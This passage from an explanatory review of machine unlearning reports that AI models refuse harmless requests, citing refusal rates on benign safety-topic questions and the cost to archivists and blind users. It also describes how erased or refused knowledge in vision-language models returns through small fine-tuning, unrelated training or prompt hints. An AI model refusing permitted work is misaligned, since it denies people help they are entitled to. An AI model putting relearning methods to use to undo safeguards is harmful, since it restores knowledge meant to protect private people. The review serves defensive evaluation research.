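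The likely reason is that the answers share a template, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowered the probability of the template's words more than that of the names. Retraining on the same kind of question restored the template, and the model then produced the names again. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the unlearned model could still complete it with the erased name.

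Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which recovery had been attributed to similarity of topic. Its datasets differed in size, so some models were retrained more than others. With equal amounts of retraining, meaningless filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

The proposed remedy is to rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, the names didn't return during retraining, and the model kept more of its knowledge about the other authors.

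Vision-language models may have the same weakness, because a developer erasing knowledge of a weapon part would probably pair every photograph with much the same question and answer. Later training on harmless objects with the question "What is this part?" could then bring back the erased name. Varying the questions would be an easy precaution.

### Thirteen methods tested on photographs of real people

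Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested relearning with photographs of ten public figures whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already name, which avoids the problem with invented people. They used 13 methods to make the model forget three of the ten. Eight methods could change the whole model, three changed only the vision encoder, and two changed selected parameters.

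They then retrained each unlearned model on 1% to 100% of the forget set, or on up to 1,000 unrelated photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using the original model's answers as training targets. The table gives results for five methods. The first figure in each cell is the share of new photographs of forgotten people in which the model named the person correctly, and the second is the share for retained people. Before unlearning, the figures were 77% and 81%.

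| Method | After unlearning | 1% of forget set | 25% of forget set | 200 unrelated images | 1,000 unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG (changes one layer) | 4 / 21 | 87 / 82 | 97 / 60 | 11 / 50 | 7 / 18 |
| UNDIAL (trains on the model's own answers with the name made less likely) | 0 / 3 | 15 / 65 | 96 / 66 | 27 / 97 | 0 / 25 |
| WGA (weighted gradient ascent) | 60 / 93 | 88 / 97 | 95 / 76 | 88 / 98 | 29 / 38 |
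| RMU | 46 / 41 | 78 / 74 | 92 / 46 | 71 / 79 | 33 / 60 |
| MMUnlearner | 0 / 87 | 0 / 86 | 45 / 88 | 0 / 99 | 0 / 34 |

SLUG, the method that earlier removed rifles and revolvers from CLIP, did worst. Retraining on 1% of the forget set, about 12 photographs, raised the model's accuracy on forgotten people from 4% to 87%. Its accuracy on the seven retained people also rose, from 21% to 82%, although none of them appeared in those photographs. The retraining can't have taught the model their names, so it must have kept them through the unlearning. This is much like the test that Deeb and Roger designed, though here it was unintended.

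The results with 25% of the forget set are harder to interpret, because that is about 300 photographs, or 100 for each person, and a model that had never seen these people might learn to name them from that many. Lin and colleagues didn't test such a model. HFRU, which changes only the vision encoder, had looked best after unlearning, when the model named forgotten people in under 1% of photographs and retained people in 99%. After retraining on a quarter of the forget set, the model named forgotten people in 97%. MMUnlearner resisted relearning best among the methods that left the model usable, but after retraining on half of the forget set, that model also named forgotten people in 84% of photographs.

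In Lin and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 unrelated images raised accuracy on forgotten people from 46% to 71% for RMU, from 60% to 88% for WGA and from 0% to 27% for UNDIAL. Accuracy on retained people also rose for at least 11 of the 13 methods, so a small amount of unrelated training seems to have undone some of the suppression. Larger amounts mainly harmed retained knowledge and didn't restore what was forgotten, which is what Lin and colleagues conclude about unrelated training in general.

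After 1,000 images, the models were worse at naming almost anyone. Three of them recognised exactly one in seven photographs of the retained people, the score a model would get by giving every face the same retained person's name. These three models also had perfect forgetting scores, but they had lost far more than their knowledge of the three people targeted for removal.

Training on unrelated data has sometimes restored erased knowledge and sometimes failed to, in both language and vision-language models, so the contrast between them is weaker than it first appears. The vision-language evidence comes from one small model, three people whose information was erased from it, and one collection of unrelated images. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred ordinary pictures could plausibly restore some erased knowledge accidentally.

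Some erased knowledge came back without any training. Adding a vague hint about the person's career to the question raised RMU's accuracy on forgotten people from 46% to 79%. The hint also raised the original model's accuracy from 77% to 90%, so only part of RMU's gain is evidence of hidden knowledge.

### Visual knowledge distillation

The most encouraging relearning result for a vision-language model comes from *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*. Its method freezes the language model and retrains the vision encoder and the connector. One part of the training makes correct answers about the forgotten people's pictures less likely. Another keeps the connector's output for retained pictures close to the original's, by adding this penalty to the loss:

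β‖f − t‖²,

where f is the connector's output in the model being changed, t is its output in the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This gives the visual parts a direct signal about what to preserve, whereas a signal based on the final answer has to travel back through the whole language model and weakens on the way. The method also deletes some neurons in the visual parts and restricts training to the weights that matter most to the forgotten people.

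On MLLMU-Bench, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on visual questions about forgotten people from 45.8% to 29.8%. Accuracy on visual questions about retained people hardly changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. The researchers then retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten visual data for five passes. The table shows accuracy on visual questions about the forgotten people in this test and the share of the lost accuracy that returned.

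| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.3% | 30.6% | 8% |
| MMUnlearner | 29.1% | 37.4% | 50% |
| MANU (deletes selected neurons) | 38.6% | 42.9% | 60% |

Visual knowledge distillation clearly did best of the three under the same test, but the test may not have been strong enough to show that the knowledge had been removed.

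The model seems to have learned very little from retraining, which is one reason for doubt. If the test questions included the 20% used for retraining, even a model with no prior knowledge of these people would have gained about 14 percentage points by memorising those answers. A gain of 1.3 points would then mean that the retraining was too weak, or that unlearning had made the visual parts of the model hard to train. If the test excluded those questions, the small gain is better evidence of forgetting, but more intensive retraining could still recover the knowledge.

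The amount of data was also small. MLLMU-Bench's smallest standard forget set has 25 people with nine visual questions each, so 20% of it would be about 45 questions. In Lin and colleagues' test, MMUnlearner withstood retraining on about 120 photographs but not on 300, so resistance to a little retraining doesn't guarantee resistance to more.

The people were also invented, and the model had learned about them through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that testing on knowledge learned this way can make unlearning look more durable than it is. The model had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly before unlearning, which left little room to measure recovery. The method also deliberately leaves the facts about each person in the frozen language model, so someone trying to recover them would only need to rebuild the link from the face to those facts. A stronger test would use real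 people, more photographs, several training settings and a comparison model that had never been trained on the people.

### Recovery cost as a standard

Recovery is hard to interpret without such a comparison, since even classifiers retrained without a class could regain part of it in tests by Dehghani and colleagues. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its unlearning method for language models and a competing one both became less effective when the models trained on the forget set again. Ordinary learning could explain some of that decline, since the forget set contains the answers.

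Slow recovery can also be misleading, because an unlearning method could make a model hard to train while leaving the knowledge in place. Such a method could score well on the measure proposed in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which judges unlearned image classifiers by how long they take to relearn. Deeb and Roger tested a language model with this kind of defence. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much from it as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

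A fairer standard puts a number on the definition of removal:

cost ratio = cost for the unlearned model / cost for the comparison model.

A ratio near 1 supports a claim of removal, and a ratio near 0 indicates suppression. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that unlearning has made the model harder to train. Testers should calculate separate ratios for examples and computation, because the two can differ. Suppose an unlearned model needs 30 photographs and 50 training steps to recognise a weapon part reliably, and the comparison model needs 40 photographs and 1,000 steps. The ratio is 0.75 for photographs but 0.05 for steps, so the model has kept much of what it knew. If the model was meant to forget a private person's face, the number of photographs may matter more, since a stranger trying to restore recognition may have only a few.

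Both models should reach the same accuracy on new photographs, and each should use the training settings that suit it best. The tester should also report how much training each model needed, because even with a ratio of 1, removal gives little protection if the part is easy to learn.

A few studies include a comparison of this kind. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators that had unlearned either a handwritten digit or an attribute of celebrity faces, and compared them with generators that had never learned it. After the same number of updates, the generators that had unlearned the digit produced it less often than the comparison model did. Every generator that had unlearned the face attribute recovered more of it than the comparison model learned. *UNO* did not run this test on ImageNet because training the comparison model would have cost too much.

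*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares relearning in three kinds of language model: one with suppressed knowledge, a new model trained from random weights to imitate the first, and one trained on filtered data. The new model is meant to reproduce the first model's behaviour without its hidden knowledge. However, training it takes as many steps as training the original, so a developer would save little compute compared with retraining on filtered data.

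For private people, a comparison that takes much less work may be possible. A tester could choose strangers the original model can't name, count the photographs and training steps it needs to learn them, and compare those counts with the numbers needed to restore the erased people. If the original model needed hundreds of photographs to learn three strangers, SLUG's recovery from 12 photographs would be clear evidence of suppression.

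Weapon components have no such ready substitute, because the original model already knows the category. The tester could use harmless parts from an obscure machine that the model can't yet identify, chosen to be about as hard to tell apart as the weapon components. The match would be imperfect, but without training another large model, the developer could estimate how much training it takes to learn such parts.

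## What developers do now: filtered data, refusals and restricted access

Companies with public vision-language models mostly handle requests to name strangers by training the model to refuse. This deliberately suppresses the knowledge, which may be enough while the weights stay on the company's own servers. The main alternative is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous material. No developer appears to have publicly described deleting experts or paths to remove visual knowledge from a released model, but companies disclose little about their training, and one may have tried it privately.

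### Naming people in photographs

OpenAI published figures on this in its 2023 system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model) for GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images. It tested the model on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and used pictures of employees to represent less public people. OpenAI could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and could reduce its accuracy to 0%. The experiments on image classifiers showed that 0% accuracy at the output reveals very little about what a model still knows.

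In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) again described training after the main run to make the models refuse. Both models and their predecessor, o1, scored perfectly on ordinary requests to identify a person. On requests designed to get around the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. The test measured refusals, so in some of the failures the model may have named the wrong person.

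More recent OpenAI documents contain less on the subject. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no section on identifying people. The *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including medical scans, rotated text and chess positions, but not naming people. Outsiders cannot judge from either document whether the newer models refuse as reliably as o3 did.

Other companies state a rule without giving figures. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its Nova 2 models do not support identifying or naming individuals. Google Cloud's *Image understanding* is more permissive, saying that Gemini is not meant for identifying people "who aren't celebrities". It describes the intended use but not how Gemini responds when someone uploads a photograph of a private individual.

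Amazon's wording could describe either a model that never learned the names or one trained not to give them. A customer might never notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who obtained the weights.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, differ even more. Alibaba Cloud promotes celebrity recognition as an improvement in *Qwen3-VL*, achieved with better and more varied training data. InternVL3.5, another open family, can barely recognise celebrities. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested the 14-billion-parameter version on four pictures each of various celebrities, and the model reliably recognised only Barack Obama and Donald Trump. It named Cristiano Ronaldo once, called him Paul Walker once and twice answered that it didn't know. The wrong name suggests ignorance more than a trained refusal, though the cause is unclear. A model with so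 little of this knowledge would be a useful comparison in relearning tests.

### Identifying weapon parts

The guides from Anthropic and Google Cloud list no restriction on identifying weapon parts. Their general rules on harmful content may still cover some requests, but a bare question like "What is this metal object?" would be hard to catch with them.

OpenAI's tests of image input don't fill the gap. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported safe replies to 98–99% of disallowed requests in four categories: hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. It had dropped its separate image tests for illicit requests and attack planning, saying that other tests of disallowed content measure those harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same kind of image test and reports a general improvement over the previous model.

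Like the safety benchmarks described earlier, all these tests measure whether a reply is safe, not what the model can recognise. None of these documents gives a figure for how often a model identifies weapon parts or refuses to, so a developer considering removal has no published baseline to improve on.

### Filtering text

The most thorough public test of filtering concerns biology text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data and left a baseline model's data unfiltered.

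Their filter has two stages, so that the expensive one sees only a small part of the data:

1. A blocklist catches documents that contain at least two suspicious terms. Another language model had compiled the terms from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. About 92% of documents in the main training data passed without further checks.
2. A small text classifier reads the documents that the blocklist caught and estimates how likely each is to be hazardous. Those above a threshold are discarded.

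The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The researchers also tried using the blocklist alone and discarding every document it flagged. In the last stage of training, which uses more specialised text, this removed 9.4% of documents. Letting the classifier keep some of the flagged documents reduced that to 5.0%, which suggests that much of what a word list catches is harmless.

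The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this resistance was more than ten times better than that of existing safeguards added after training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Filtering has an advantage over the unlearning methods in earlier sections because a perfectly filtered model is the retrained reference model. Its developer has to show only that the filter missed little, not that hidden knowledge is gone. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train these models, so an attacker could go further and still need far less computation than the developer. The models were also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered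 one answered 50% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It's uncertain how well the result holds for much larger models, which may work out more of the missing knowledge from the rest of their training data.

The clearest limitation of filtering is that the model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining the model with supplying the information.

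### Filtering pictures

A word list can filter pictures only by their captions, and someone selling an unmarked weapon part may caption the picture "box of old machine parts". To catch such pictures, the developer would need an image classifier that recognises weapon components, and would have to build the hazardous ability in order to withhold it from the main model. A caption filter could also discard many harmless pictures. If it caught 8.4% of the pictures, the share of documents that O'Brien's blocklist caught in the main training data, and weapon components made up 0.01% of the collection, the developer would discard about 840 pictures for every one that showed a weapon component.

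Even a perfect filter might give little protection, because a network trained only on harmless pictures can still learn most of the features needed to recognise a firing pin. The classifiers retrained without a class similarly learned most of the features for recognising that class.

Faces may be a better target, because a developer can blur every face in the training pictures without knowing whose it is and keep the rest of each picture. Switching off face-selective units made recognition of seat belts and cradles worse, but a model trained on blurred pictures could still learn about them. It would probably lose some accuracy on things worn or held near the face, such as masks and harmonicas, and it would be much worse at reading expressions. Blurring might make the model worse at matching faces as well as naming people, since Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects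 were poor at telling faces apart. Anyone with the weights and a public collection of celebrity photographs could try to train the ability back in.

*Safe-LLaVA* (2026) applies data curation to vision-language models. It provides a training dataset designed to protect biometric privacy, along with models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters that use the same designs as LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-1.5. Because the designs match, researchers can measure how much general ability is lost by training on the cleaner data. But LLaVA-1.5 starts from a pretrained CLIP encoder. If the privacy-preserving version does too, its encoder was already trained on unfiltered pictures of people, and cleaning the later data would mainly affect the model's text output about them.

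### Hosted models and released weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users see only its answers. The developer can use separate classifiers to check each request and reply, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and correct a weakness for everyone at once. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can also make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Conversely, a company could relax refusals about weapon parts for a customs service whose identity it has checked.

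None of this works once the weights are public. People who download a model can remove the classifiers, train away the refusals and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call such arbitrary modification the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Suppression is therefore a reasonable choice for closed models such as Claude or Gemini but a poor one for Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public, even if all three contain the same knowledge.

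Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which gives them part of the power that a download would. Someone could also steal a hosted model's weights. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights and restricts access to them, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, but the same precautions also protect every refusal it has learned.

Hosting also limits what removal can achieve, because hosted models often come with tools. OpenAI's o3, for example, can crop a photograph and search the web. If OpenAI deleted o3's knowledge of weapon components, the model might still identify one by finding it in an online parts catalogue, and only a refusal or an outside filter would stop it.

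### The cost to legitimate users

Claude's rule against identifying people makes no exception for a picture archivist working with unlabelled press photographs. Gemini's rule would allow the archivist to identify film stars in the photographs, but not the photographer's assistant. Neither rule allows a blind user to find out which cousin is in a family photograph, although the cousin might be happy to be recognised. There is clearly demand for the ability, since Alibaba Cloud presents celebrity recognition as useful in daily life and professional work.

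Models also refuse requests that nobody meant to block. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models on harmless questions about safety-related topics. On the standard test, rather than the harder one, o3 answered 84% and o4-mini 81%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its recent predecessors. Still, baggage screeners and bomb-disposal teams ask the kind of question that sounds dangerous.

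Such users could try to supply the knowledge that a filtered or edited model lacks. A screening team could attach labelled photographs from its own reference collection and ask which one matches the scan. Some Claude models accept up to 600 images in one request, so the collection could be fairly large. However, *VLMs Need Words* argues that vision-language models neglect visual detail and rely on things they can name, so a model that has lost the names of weapon parts may also be worse at comparing them. The same weakness would make it harder for a buyer to identify parts by giving the model a stolen manual.

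### Comparing the options

Developers can build routing into a model during training, as GRAM does with removable modules, or add it to a finished model, as REX does with removable experts. This table's evidence on retraining comes from language models.

| Approach | Precision | Resistance to retraining | Cost to the developer | Can the developer restore the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Can depend on the question and the user, but blocks some harmless requests | Weak | No new main training run | Yes, even for one user |
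| Filtering | Depends on the filter; word lists discard much harmless material | Strong for biology text | Under 1% extra computation, but only before training | Only with more training |
| Modules built in during training | One module per subject; related knowledge may go with it | About as strong as filtering in small tests | Labels and a special training run | Yes, by switching the module on |
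| Experts added to a finished model | Large losses in neighbouring subjects | Partial | Extra training on a finished model | Yes, by keeping the deleted experts |

Refusal is the most precise method because it can depend on what someone asks. Given a photograph of a woman on a train, a model can describe her coat but refuse to name her. Filtering and routing act on knowledge, so they affect a customs officer's question and a smuggler's in the same way.

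A company that wants one model for the public and another for approved users would have to train twice with filtering, whereas routing with modules or added experts would let it train once and release two versions, as Jin and colleagues propose for REX. This saves the most training when there are several hazardous subjects and different customers need different combinations of them.

Whether a developer should be able to restore a deleted ability depends on the target. For weapon components, a developer may want to keep the deleted part for bomb-disposal teams. A private person who asks to be forgotten probably doesn't want the deleted part kept, because the company or a thief could still use it to name them.
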